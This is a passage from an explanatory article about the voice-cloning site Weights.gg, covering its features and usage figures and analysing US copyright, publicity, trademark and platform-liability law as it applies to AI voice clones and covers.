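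A model of a cartoon character such as Bugs Bunny learns the voice of the human actor in the recordings. If several actors have played the part, the result depends on whose recordings the maker used.

### Images, video and chat characters

In October 2023 AI Search recommended Weights.gg only as a place to find voices. The company later added tools for making and editing images and video. Users could train image models on their own pictures, much as they trained voices. *What is Weights.gg?*, an entry in the SeekTool directory, describes the same process for images, audio and video, in which users sign up, choose a medium, then save the result or share it with the community.

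The site also had AI characters that users could chat with. According to Moge, the characters remembered past conversations and changed their mood in response. Replay gained a song generator that, according to Wondershare, accepted a description of up to 300 characters and lyrics of up to 600. Unlike a cover, a generated song didn't need an existing recording.

None of these sources gives a date for the additions, which fit the slogan on the company's MuseHub page, "The home of AI creativity". That slogan doesn't mention voices, but the phone app's full name was *Weights: AI Voice Covers*.

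### How large the site was

The published figures range from thousands to millions because they count different things.

| Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 voices | By November 2025 | THEJO AI |
| Over 35,000 models | Undated | AI Search |
| Over 2.2 million visits a month, at the peak | Published around March 2026; peak month not given | AudioCleaner AI |
| More than 275,000 downloads of the phone app | March 2026 | Spark by MWM |
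| About 37,900 to 75,700 installations of the phone app | Around December 2025 | AppGoblin |
| "Millions of members" | By December 2025 | The company's own app description |
| 5 million creators | 2026, after the sale | FundBat |

The two figures for the catalogue don't necessarily conflict, since a library of 35,000 models would contain more than 5,000 voices. THEJO AI may also have been counting voices for speech, repeating an old number or wrong. The 35,000 models represented fewer than 35,000 people because popular singers had several models each. At about 75 megabytes per model, the collection would have taken up about 2.6 terabytes without the index files, which would fit on one external hard drive.

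The figures for the phone app conflict. Spark by MWM's figure is at least three and a half times as high as AppGoblin's, and three months of growth is unlikely to account for the difference. AppGoblin's range is almost exactly 50 to 100 times the 757 ratings it lists, so it probably comes from a rule of thumb based on ratings. Spark by MWM doesn't explain its method. Apple hasn't published a number that would settle the matter, so the app may have had well under 100,000 users or several times as many.

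The 2.2 million visits in the website's busiest month could have come from fewer than 100,000 people who opened it every day or from more than a million occasional users. Even if every visit came from a different person, fewer than half of FundBat's 5 million creators could have used the website that month. The larger numbers therefore probably include every account ever opened, even those of people who made one cover and never returned.

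Adding the figures would count many people more than once, because the same person could have an account, visit the website and install the phone app. People who used only Replay might not appear in any of the figures.

The audience was international, but sources differ on which countries used the site most. Moge attributes 12.8% of visits to China, 11.2% to Russia and 5.0% to the United States, with Egypt and Mexico next at under 3% each. AudioCleaner AI lists the United States, Russia and South Korea as the strongest markets. The two may have used data from different months. On Moge's figures, nearly two thirds of visits came from countries outside its top five, and most of the audience was outside the United States, although the site was run from San Francisco and known for American celebrities.

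## What rights a singer, actor or politician has in a cloned voice

Suppose a fan trains a voice model on Taylor Swift's albums and posts it on a site like Weights.gg. The fan then uses it to convert Dolly Parton's vocal on the 1973 recording of "Jolene" into Swift's voice, keeps the original backing, and uploads the cover to YouTube with Swift's name in the title. US law gives Swift several narrow rights to object to parts of this, but no single right that covers all of it. Her rights depend on the state and on what the fan does with the clone. Some of the strongest claims belong to the owners of "Jolene".

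| Step | Right it touches | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Copying Swift's albums to train the model | Copyright in the recordings and in the songs on them | The owners of those copyrights |
| Publishing the voice model | Right of publicity, especially in Tennessee | Swift |
| Copying "Jolene" and its backing track | Copyright in the song, and separately in the 1973 recording | The song's publisher and the record company |
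| Releasing the cover | The same two copyrights, and Swift's right of publicity | All of them |
| Suggesting that Swift sang or approved it | Right of publicity and trademark law | Swift |

### Copyright protects recordings, not voices

A commercial track has one copyright in the song (the melody and words) and another in the sound recording. Saving an album to train a model copies both. Taylor Swift can object to the copying of her recordings because she owns them, including those of her first six albums, which she bought back in 2025. Many singers don't own their recordings, so the claim belongs to their record companies.

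The fan's likely defence is fair use, which excuses some copying after weighing its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Two California judges accepted this defence for AI training in June 2025, in cases about books and for different reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context*. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, by Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami, distinguishes voice cloning from cases in which the developer wasn't trying to replicate the original. A Swift model's only purpose is to sound like Swift, which makes it harder to argue that the copying served a new purpose. But copyright doesn't protect her voice, so a court might not count competition from sound-alikes against the fan.

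Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a recording controls copies, remixes and alterations of its actual sounds. That control doesn't extend to a new recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", even if it imitates the old one. A tribute singer can therefore record an exact imitation of Taylor Swift's singing on a record without infringing the copyright in that recording.

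Whether an AI cover counts as a new recording may depend on how the fan made it. If the fan sang "Jolene" and converted that performance, the vocal looks like an independent recording. But in the example, the fan converted Parton's own vocal and RVC preserved her timing and melody, so the record company could argue that the result is an altered version of her recording. That question isn't settled. The backing track is a much easier case because the cover contains the actual sound of the 1973 band.

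The song itself is easier to license. Section 115 of the same Act lets anyone release an audio cover of a published song by paying a set royalty, without asking the songwriter. The licence doesn't cover someone else's recording or using the song in a video. A fan who hired a band, sang the lead part and released only audio could therefore clear all the rights in "Jolene" and still face a claim over the use of Swift's voice.

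### Lehrman v. Lovo

A federal court in Manhattan considered most of these claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, which voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage brought against Lovo, the seller of a text-to-speech service. Judge J. Paul Oetken sets out the actors' account in *Opinion and Order* (2025). People working for Lovo hired them through the freelance marketplace Fiverr, under screen names that didn't reveal the company. Lehrman received $1,200 for recordings that the buyer said were only for academic research. Sage received $400 for what the buyer called test scripts for radio advertisements. In 2023 they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman, and discovered that Lovo was selling clones of both actors as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

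Lovo said it had permission and asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling of July 10, 2025 decided only which claims could continue. The table also includes the smaller state-law claims, which Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* summarises.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright: playing Sage's real recording in promotions | Continued | Lovo's licence plausibly didn't cover this |
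| Copyright: training on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint didn't explain how training works |
| Copyright: the clones' output | Dismissed | Imitating a voice is not copying a recording |
| Copyright: helping customers infringe | Dismissed | The actors hadn't shown that customers copied any recording |
| Trademark law: false association and false advertising | Dismissed | The voices were the product, not a brand, and the advertising claims didn't qualify |
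| New York Civil Rights Law | Continued | It covers commercial use of a recognisable voice, including a clone |
| New York consumer protection law | Continued | Lovo allegedly promised customers rights it didn't have |
| Breach of contract | Continued | The Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Dismissed | Other claims covered the same ground, or the trademark reasoning applied |

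Oetken applied section 114(b) to the clones' output and held that imitation doesn't become copying because the technology has improved. He left open what would happen if a clone exactly reproduced the words and sounds of a protected recording. His ruling also doesn't settle the "Jolene" question, because Lovo's software worked from text and didn't convert another singer's recording.

The training claim failed because the complaint did not explain the training process. A plaintiff suing over an RVC model could explain it more easily, since the code is public and the program visibly saves, cuts up and processes the recordings.

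For the trademark claims, Oetken relied on an older case about a calendar with photographs of Babe Ruth. The photographs were part of the calendar's content and didn't indicate to buyers that Ruth's family had made or approved it. Lehrman's voice was likewise the content of Lovo's recordings. Swift's voice in a cover clearly labelled as AI would also be content, but if the fan passed the track off as a leaked Swift single, Swift would have a much better argument that listeners were misled about its source.

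The most useful part of the decision for performers concerns sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which require a plaintiff to show that someone used their voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without written consent. Lovo argued that the law didn't cover digital replicas of living people, since the state had amended it in 2021 to add replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed, because New York courts had already applied the law to computer-generated images of the living. Giving the voices invented names didn't protect Lovo either, if people could recognise them.

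The law has a one-year time limit, but Oetken accepted that new clips from a clone may restart it. If other courts agree, a singer who discovers an old voice model could still sue over recent uses of it. In the "Jolene" example, the bigger obstacle is that the voice must be used for advertising or trade. A fan's free upload may not meet that requirement, but a track the fan sells probably would.

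Lehrman and Sage filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, according to *lerhman v lovo*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo again asked for dismissal, and the court scheduled a hearing for June 16, 2026. The hearing never took place because Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company is liquidated, on May 27, and Oetken paused the case the next day. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities presumably don't include anything the actors might win. The case has therefore produced no ruling on whether training a voice clone is fair use.

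### The right of publicity

New York's law is one version of the right of publicity. The best-known cases about singers come from California and involve human imitators.

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a Ford commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the song and didn't use Midler's name or picture. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that she could sue anyway. Under California's judge-made law, a company can't deliberately imitate the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

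Tom Waits publicly refused to do commercials. Frito-Lay's agency wanted something like his song "Step Right Up" for a Doritos radio advertisement, and hired a musician to imitate him. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. It also accepted that the imitation could violate federal trademark law by making listeners think Waits endorsed the snack. It struck out a further $100,000 because that would have compensated him twice.

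Using a voice model instead of an imitator wouldn't help an advertiser, because the wrong is using the singer's identity to sell something. But both cases were about commercials, so they give Swift a strong claim against a company that uses a clone of her voice to sell crisps, and a weaker one against a fan who posts the clone singing "Jolene" for free.

California also has a statute, Civil Code section 3344, against knowingly using someone's voice on products or in advertising without consent. The court in *Midler* read it as covering only a person's actual voice, so it didn't apply to the backing singer's imitation. It is unclear whether a clone counts as an actual voice or an imitation, since the sound derives from Swift's recordings but she never sang the line. A separate section, which the state extended to digital replicas in 2025, protects performers for 70 years after their deaths.

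California courts are now considering AI voices directly. The former NPR host David Greene sued Google over a voice in NotebookLM, a product that can turn documents into a spoken discussion. In October 2026 a judge rejected Google's attempt to end the case at the outset (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Google must now answer the claims, but the ruling doesn't decide whether Greene wins.

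Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in force since July 1, 2024, fits voice models much more closely. It defines a voice to include a simulation that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person, which avoids the California problem. It also makes people liable for making someone's voice available to the public if they know that the person hasn't authorised it. This clause doesn't require an advertisement or a sale, so it could apply to the free cover of "Jolene".

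Another clause applies to anyone who makes available software, an algorithm or another technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation. The Swift model is an obvious candidate because it does nothing else. RVC itself is much harder to fit under the clause because it can be trained on anyone's voice, including the user's own. A library of models is somewhere in between, and the liability of the site that hosts it also depends on other rules.

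The Act exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, including news, criticism, satire and parody. A straightforward cover of "Jolene" doesn't obviously comment on anything, although the fan could argue that it is artistic expression.

### The NO FAKES Act

A bill in Congress, the NO FAKES Act of 2026 (S. 4591), would replace some of this variation between states with a national right. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, says it would give every individual control over the use of their voice and visual likeness in digital replicas. People and companies that make or distribute an unauthorised replica would be liable. Neither Lehrman nor Swift would have to prove they were famous to be covered.

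The version of the bill that senators introduced in April 2025 defined a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. Much like the Tennessee clause, it also covered products and services primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specific people. It exempted news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, within limits. If the 2026 bill keeps this approach, the Swift model and the "Jolene" cover would raise separate claims.

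The Senate Judiciary Committee approved S. 4591 unanimously on June 18, 2026. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt still raised First Amendment concerns, and that Alex Padilla commented on the duties the bill would place on online platforms. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, an aggregator's summary, mentions penalties of up to $750,000 and a ten-year limit on licences for replicas.

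The committee vote is the latest known step in the Senate. Tech Jack Solutions reported in June that the House committee had not yet taken up its version. The bill is not law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### When the voice belongs to a politician

If the fan used a Donald Trump model instead, the rights in "Jolene" would be the same. The training recordings might be easier to use legally, because US copyright doesn't protect works that federal officials create as part of their duties. That rule usually makes a White House recording of a presidential address free to copy, but it doesn't cover a television network's interview with Trump.

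Trump could object to an advertiser using his cloned voice, as Midler objected to an advertiser imitating hers. He would find it much harder to stop a political joke. New York's law doesn't cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, as Oetken notes, and the First Amendment gives political speech especially strong protection nationwide.

In 2024, Christopher Kohls made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of her voice mocked her own candidacy. California then passed a law against certain deceptive election material, which Kohls challenged in *Kohls v. Bonta*. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment.

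Parody isn't a complete defence for the fan, however. In copyright law, it works best when the new version comments on the original song. A Trump "Jolene" that makes fun of Trump but doesn't comment on the song may be strong political speech and still infringe the rights in the recording.

Regulators can punish some deceptive uses of a cloned voice without proving that anyone used the voice commercially. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, voters received calls in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million under rules against falsifying caller identification.

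### When the voice belongs to a cartoon character

A cover sung in a cloned Bugs Bunny voice involves at least two sets of rights, those of Warner Bros., which owns the character, and those of the actor who supplied the voice.

Copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character as well as the cartoons it appears in. It probably doesn't protect the character's voice alone, for the same reason it doesn't protect Swift's. But a user who posts a model normally adds the character's name and picture, and the cover may include a catchphrase, all of which give the studio more to object to. The picture can also serve as a trademark. In the Babe Ruth case that Oetken cites, the court contrasted photographs of a person with portraits of a cartoon character, which buyers can more easily recognize as a sign of where a product comes from.

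An actor still has rights in their voice when listeners associate it with a cartoon character. In *Lahr v. Adell Chemical Co.* (1962), a federal appeals court let the actor Bert Lahr sue over a commercial in which a cartoon duck spoke in an imitation of his voice. In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), two actors from the television series *Cheers* could sue over robots that resembled them, even though the bars displaying the robots had a licence from the studio. A licence from Warner Bros. might therefore not be enough to clone Bugs Bunny's voice.

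The actor has difficulty showing that people recognise a person and not just the character. This is easier for an actor with a famous natural voice than for one who sounds completely different in the role. It is harder still if listeners associate the character with an actor other than the one in the training recordings.

### Voiceprints and sound trademarks

Because these rights leave gaps, performers have started using laws that weren't written for voice cloning. One is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting certain biometric data, including voiceprints. Capitol News Illinois reported that journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine proposed class actions in Chicago's federal court in May 2026. *BIPA AI Class Action*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Loevy + Loevy, lists the defendants as Adobe,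 Google, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung.

The seven plaintiffs in the Google case include the broadcasters Carol Marin and Philip Rogers. According to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*, they say Google extracted voiceprints from thousands of hours of recorded speech to train the models behind products such as Gemini Live and NotebookLM. Independent musicians had already brought three similar suits against Google and the makers of the AI music generators Suno and Udio.

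This approach has advantages over the right of publicity. The plaintiffs don't need to be famous or find a recording that sounds like them, because the alleged wrong happens when a company collects the data. But they do have to show that the company collected a voiceprint, not just a recording. That question is difficult for an RVC model, because the program stores features designed mainly to capture the words, and the finished network can reproduce a voice but isn't built to identify anyone.

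Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a judge in a different case, about Meta's Messenger service, let the claims continue because a similar factual question was still in dispute. The parties disagreed about whether Meta had obtained voice recordings in a way that could identify the speaker. In late July 2026, Google and Meta asked for the new cases to be dismissed, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). No ruling on those requests has come to light.

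Taylor Swift's company applied on April 24, 2026 to trademark recordings of her saying "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" and "Hey, it's Taylor", and an image of her on stage. A legal expert cited in *Taylor Swift files to trademark her voice and image* (Sherman, 2026) suggests that the aim is to protect against AI misuse. The applications were still pending on August 12, according to *Can Trademark Law Protect Voice and Likeness From AI?* (Abramovitch, Chernyak and colleagues, 2026). By then Lionel Richie and the Backstreet Boys' company had also filed applications, including one for "hi, we're the Backstreet Boys".

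Registration would help Swift against a clone that used one of those phrases, or something confusingly similar. It probably wouldn't give her control over every use of her voice. In the Babe Ruth case, the court refused to give his daughters rights over every photograph of him, even though they had registered his name as a trademark. The fan's "Jolene" contains neither of Swift's phrases, so her new trademarks would add little to her case.

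### Should fan covers be left alone?

There is a reasonable argument for tolerating the "Jolene" cover. People have always imitated famous singers, and section 114(b) deliberately allows this. If Swift hasn't recorded "Jolene", fans have no version of hers to buy, so a free and clearly labelled clone may not cost her a sale. Some artists also welcome voice cloning. In 2023 the musician Grimes invited people to use an AI version of her voice and offered to split the royalties from successful songs.

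Strict rules could also lead platforms to remove material that the law is supposed to protect. According to Ground News, the industry group NetChoice and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the NO FAKES Act, and NetChoice warned that platforms would have a financial incentive to take down lawful material. A platform can't easily tell whether a Trump song is a political parody, and deleting it is safer than risking a large penalty.

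A human impressionist takes time to learn one voice, but anyone who downloads a model can produce new songs in a singer's voice all day. The singer doesn't get to choose the lyrics, the quality or the political message. Even if no particular song loses sales, a large supply of imitations could make the real voice less valuable. One of the witnesses supporting Lehrman and Sage said of voice acting that a clone "waters down the actor's product". The clone is a direct substitute for working actors, who sell the use of their voices by the job.

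The argument for leaving fans alone is stronger for a cover than for the voice model used to make it. Listeners can judge a finished song by its label, its content and whether anyone is making money from it. A person who publishes the model can't know what others will do with it, and the file used to make a harmless cover of "Jolene" can also be used to make a fake endorsement. A singer who is happy with non-commercial, clearly labelled covers can therefore reasonably object to unrestricted downloads of the voice model.

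## When a site answers for the voice clones its users upload

Suppose the fan posts the Taylor Swift model on Weights.gg, and another user converts "Jolene" with it. Swift and the owner of Dolly Parton's recording may prefer to sue the site, since the fans are probably anonymous and can't pay much. Their chances of winning depend largely on what the site's own computers did. An ordinary hosting site stores users' files and sends copies on request. Weights.gg did this and also trained models and converted audio on its servers. It also gave away Replay, which could do the same work on the user's computer.

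Three US rules matter most. Section 512(c) of the Copyright Act is a safe harbour that can spare a site from damages when its users store infringing files there. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act can block many other claims over content that someone else created. Even without a safe harbour, a copyright owner has to show that the site is liable, and the Supreme Court made one route to liability much narrower in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026. No court is known to have applied these rules to a library of voice models, so the entries below are predictions.

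| What Weights.gg did | Section 512(c), against copyright claims | Section 230, against right of publicity claims | Contributory copyright liability after *Cox* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored users' models and covers | Available if the company met the conditions | Available in California's federal courts, but not in Pennsylvania's | Unlikely unless the company encouraged infringement |
| Trained models on its servers | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unlikely, but the company might be liable for its own copying |
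| Converted audio on its servers | Doubtful | Doubtful | The same |
| Supplied Replay | Mostly irrelevant, because the files were on users' computers | Doubtful, because the company made the program | Unlikely, because the program has lawful uses |

### The copyright safe harbour

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the safe harbour protects sites from monetary liability for their users' infringement if the sites remove infringing material quickly and meet certain other conditions.

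A site first has to register an agent to receive complaints. The U.S. Copyright Office requires a separate registration for each legal entity, even when one company owns another. Weights.gg's phone app listed Paulson Court Inc. as its publisher, so if a different company ran the website, one registration wouldn't have covered both.

The site also needs a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. The policy doesn't have to work perfectly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) Safe Harbor Provisions for Online Service Providers* (2020), but the site has to apply it in earnest. The internet provider Cox failed this condition, according to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). It had a 13-strike policy, but over two years it cut off only 32 subscribers for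 repeat infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

The copyright owner then sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing file. For the "Jolene" cover, the record company would name Parton's 1973 recording and give the address of the cover. The site has to remove the file "expeditiously", but the law sets no specific deadline. If the user objects, the site can restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court.

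A site doesn't have to search for infringement, but it must act even without a notice if it knows that a specific file infringes or knows facts that make this obvious. Ochoa explains that courts have interpreted this narrowly, so a general awareness that many users convert hit records isn't enough. An employee who played the "Jolene" cover and recognised the original band, however, would have knowledge about a specific file.

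Under the last condition, a site loses protection if it has the right and ability to control the infringing activity and also receives a financial benefit directly from it. Being able to delete files or ban users doesn't count as control by itself, since every site that complies with notices can do both. The Congressional Research Service says that inducing users to upload infringing material, for example, might count.

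A federal judge in California considered all these conditions in *Harrington v. Pinterest* in January 2026, a case that Internet Cases' *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward* also summarises. A photographer sued the image-sharing site Pinterest, without first sending a takedown notice, after a notification displayed one of his pictures. The judge ruled for Pinterest, holding that choosing pictures for users by algorithm didn't amount to control and that Pinterest's general advertising income wasn't a direct benefit from this picture.

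On that reasoning, Weights.gg could probably have ranked its makers and run a feed of covers without losing protection. Asking users to upload covers of particular hit records would have been much riskier.

A notice about the voice model would be harder to judge than one about the cover. The model's files contain no playable songs, and courts haven't settled whether a model trained on copyrighted music is an infringing copy of it. But a site that refuses a notice risks being wrong, while it loses almost nothing by deleting one of several Swift models. A cautious site would therefore remove many models that a court might have allowed.

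### Training and conversion on the site's servers

Section 512(c) covers infringement that happens because a user stored something on the site. In *Harrington*, the judge stressed that Pinterest gave access to the photograph without altering it. Earlier courts also accepted automatic processing that makes an upload easier to view, such as converting a video to another format.

Training a Swift model goes further, because it turns her recordings into a new file with a purpose other than making her albums easier to play. Weights.gg could reply that its servers only carried out the user's instructions. In a 2008 case about a remote video recorder, a federal appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy, not the company that owned the machine. Even if the safe harbour didn't apply, this argument would help Weights.gg deny that it had copied the albums.

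The option to paste a YouTube address weakens both arguments, because the user hasn't uploaded a recording and another computer has to fetch it. Record companies sued Udio, the maker of an AI music generator, alleging that it bypassed YouTube's technical protections to collect training material. On April 15, 2026, a federal judge in New York allowed that claim to continue, according to Internet Cases. Bypassing a technical protection is a separate violation from copying the song, and section 512(c) covers only copyright infringement. How Weights.gg fetched audio from YouTube isn't public, so it's unclear whether the same claim would have worked against it.

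Conversion raises the same problem. When a server turns Parton's vocal into Swift's and puts it back over the 1973 backing track, it creates a file that no user uploaded. If the user then posts the cover, the site stores it at the user's direction, so the safe harbour might apply to the posting but not the conversion.

### Why Swift's own claim follows different rules

Swift's complaint about her voice isn't a copyright claim, so section 512(c) doesn't cover it. Weights.gg could have removed every file named in a copyright notice and still faced a suit under the right of publicity. Its main defence would have been Section 230, which prevents the law from treating a site as the publisher of information that somebody else provided.

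Section 230 has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Copyright and federal trademark law clearly fall within it, but the right of publicity comes mostly from state law, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers state laws.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims covers only federal claims. Otherwise websites would have to follow dozens of different state laws, which Section 230 was partly meant to prevent. Courts in the Ninth Circuit have since used the decision to dismiss right-of-publicity claims against websites.

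The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took the opposite view in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a television newscaster, found that a dating app had used her photograph in a Facebook advertisement. Two of the three judges let her publicity claim against Facebook continue. They noted that Congress had written "intellectual property" without the word "federal", and had mentioned state law elsewhere in the statute when it wanted to treat state law differently. The dissenting judge thought it unlikely that Congress would protect sites from state criminal laws but expose them to a confusing mix of publicity laws.

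Goldman (2021), in *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Publicity Rights Claims*, favours the Ninth Circuit's result but admits that the plain wording may support the opposite one. Goldman's best evidence is a later federal trade secrets law, in which Congress specified that the new rights were not intellectual property. That would have made little sense if Congress had wanted sites to face claims under that law over users' posts. But this is indirect evidence about a law Congress passed two decades earlier, and it doesn't change the exception's wording. Federal trial courts in New Hampshire and New York had already taken the broader view before *Hepp*, according to *Analyzing the Circuit Split over CDA Section 230(e)(2)* (2023).

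The outcome could therefore depend on where Weights.gg, a San Francisco company, was sued. In a California federal court, Section 230 would probably protect it from a right-of-publicity claim over a model it merely stored. If Swift sued in Tennessee under the ELVIS Act, neither appeals court's ruling would bind the judge.

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 can still lose. Goldman thought Hepp should lose anyway, because Pennsylvania's law makes a publisher liable only if it actually knew the use was unauthorised. A singer who wants to use such a law should therefore write to the site first, even though no statutory takedown procedure applies.

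A federal voice right would end the disagreement, since even the Ninth Circuit accepts that Section 230 doesn't cover federal intellectual property. The RIAA (2024), the American record companies' trade association, made this argument to the Copyright Office. According to Jenner & Block's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues “Digital Replica” Report*, the Office's July 2024 report proposed a similar solution, in which sites would lose Section 230 protection for digital replicas but gain a safe harbour if they removed unauthorised ones quickly after learning of them.

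### Whether Section 230 covers generated audio

Section 230 protects a site only from liability for content that someone else provides. A site that helps create the unlawful part of a recording can't use that protection for the recording. By generating recordings on its own servers, Weights.gg could have lost a defence that a site hosting only the models would have had.

*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares two rulings that suggest where Section 230's protection might end. The same California judge issued both on March 24, 2026, in cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithms had spread advertisements using their likenesses. Section 230 blocked the case because the scammers alone had made the content. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged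 that Meta's AI tool had written text and generated images for the scammers. The judge held that this material could be Meta's own creation and refused to apply Section 230.

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the *Bouck* ruling unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit. The judge made it early in the case, assuming the allegations were true, and in June dismissed the case because federal securities law barred the claims. The ruling therefore shows how one judge approached the question but doesn't settle it.

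A former congressman who co-wrote Section 230 told Reason that a company qualifies for its protection only if it stays out of creating the content. Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*. The chatbot company Character.AI hadn't tried the defence in a lawsuit against it, a commentator told Fortune (2025). Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply the section to generative AI early in a case.

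The site's responsibility is less clear for voice conversion than for a chatbot or Meta's advertising tool. Weights.gg could argue that its server only combined one user's audio with another user's voice model. But the server produced the sound of Swift singing "Jolene", which is what she would sue over. The argument is weaker still if Weights.gg also trained the model. It is also weaker when a user types text for the model to speak, because the company's software then supplies the whole delivery. A judge who followed *Bouck* would probably let Swift's claim continue.

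### Cox v. Sony

Before 2026, most courts held a company liable for contributory copyright infringement if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Under that test, a record company could have built a case against Weights.gg by sending detailed notices and waiting to see whether the site ignored them.

Sony and other record companies used this strategy against Cox. They sent more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music files in 2013 and 2014. A jury awarded them $1 billion for 10,017 works. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Cox wasn't liable for contributory infringement.

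Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this in two ways:

- The provider induced infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts.
- The provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service isn't capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

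A provider isn't liable merely because it knows that some customers infringe and continues to serve them. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but wanted to keep a third basis for liability, for companies that knowingly and deliberately help an infringer. They warned that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because providers would no longer need it.

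A voice-model site has a good argument under the tailoring test because people can use it to clone their own voices, use the voice of a singer who has agreed, or invent a character. Replay has an even stronger argument because it resembles the video recorder in the Supreme Court's 1984 *Sony* decision. The company supplied a product with lawful uses and, when everything ran locally, played no part in how people used it.

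Inducement is the greater risk. In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court found inducement in the conduct of two file-sharing companies that had courted former Napster users, made no attempt to filter out infringing files and earned more from advertising as people shared more. A record company suing Weights.gg could point out that the phone app was called *Weights: AI Voice Covers* and imported songs from YouTube. Weights.gg could reply that some covers are legal, for example when the user sings the song and gets a licence for it. Advertising that told users to convert hit records would be much better evidence than the app's name.

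The record company also has to show that somebody infringed a copyright, and the contributory claim in *Lehrman v. Lovo* failed on that point. If a user sings an original song and converts it with the Swift model, a record company may have no infringement to sue over.

*Cox* helps hosts less than it helps internet providers. Mondaq's *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox v. Sony Means* describes the decision as limited to companies that don't themselves copy, host, distribute or publish the infringing material. Weights.gg did several of these things, so it could face a claim for direct infringement, which doesn't require knowledge or intent.

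Weights.gg could also face vicarious liability, which applies when a company can control an infringement and profits directly from it. Most courts accept the power to close an account as enough control for vicarious liability, although that power alone doesn't disqualify a host from the safe harbour. The dispute would then be about whether Weights.gg profited directly from the infringement. Cox had already defeated the vicarious claim in a lower court because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they infringed. Weights.gg could argue the same about its paid plans, but a record company would answer that people subscribed to make covers of famous songs. Ochoa expects hosts to keep their notice-and-takedown systems because section 512(c) protects them from direct and vicarious claims as well as contributory ones.

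*Cox* doesn't govern publicity claims, and it may or may not affect trademark claims. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a company can be liable if it continues to supply someone it has reason to know is infringing a trademark. Ochoa predicts that defendants will now challenge that standard. Unless they succeed, a site that ignores complaints about a cover falsely marketed as a real Swift single takes a greater risk than *Cox* alone would suggest.

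### AI Hub and Voicify

Record companies began acting against voice-cloning communities in 2023, but the best-known disputes didn't produce a ruling on voice models.

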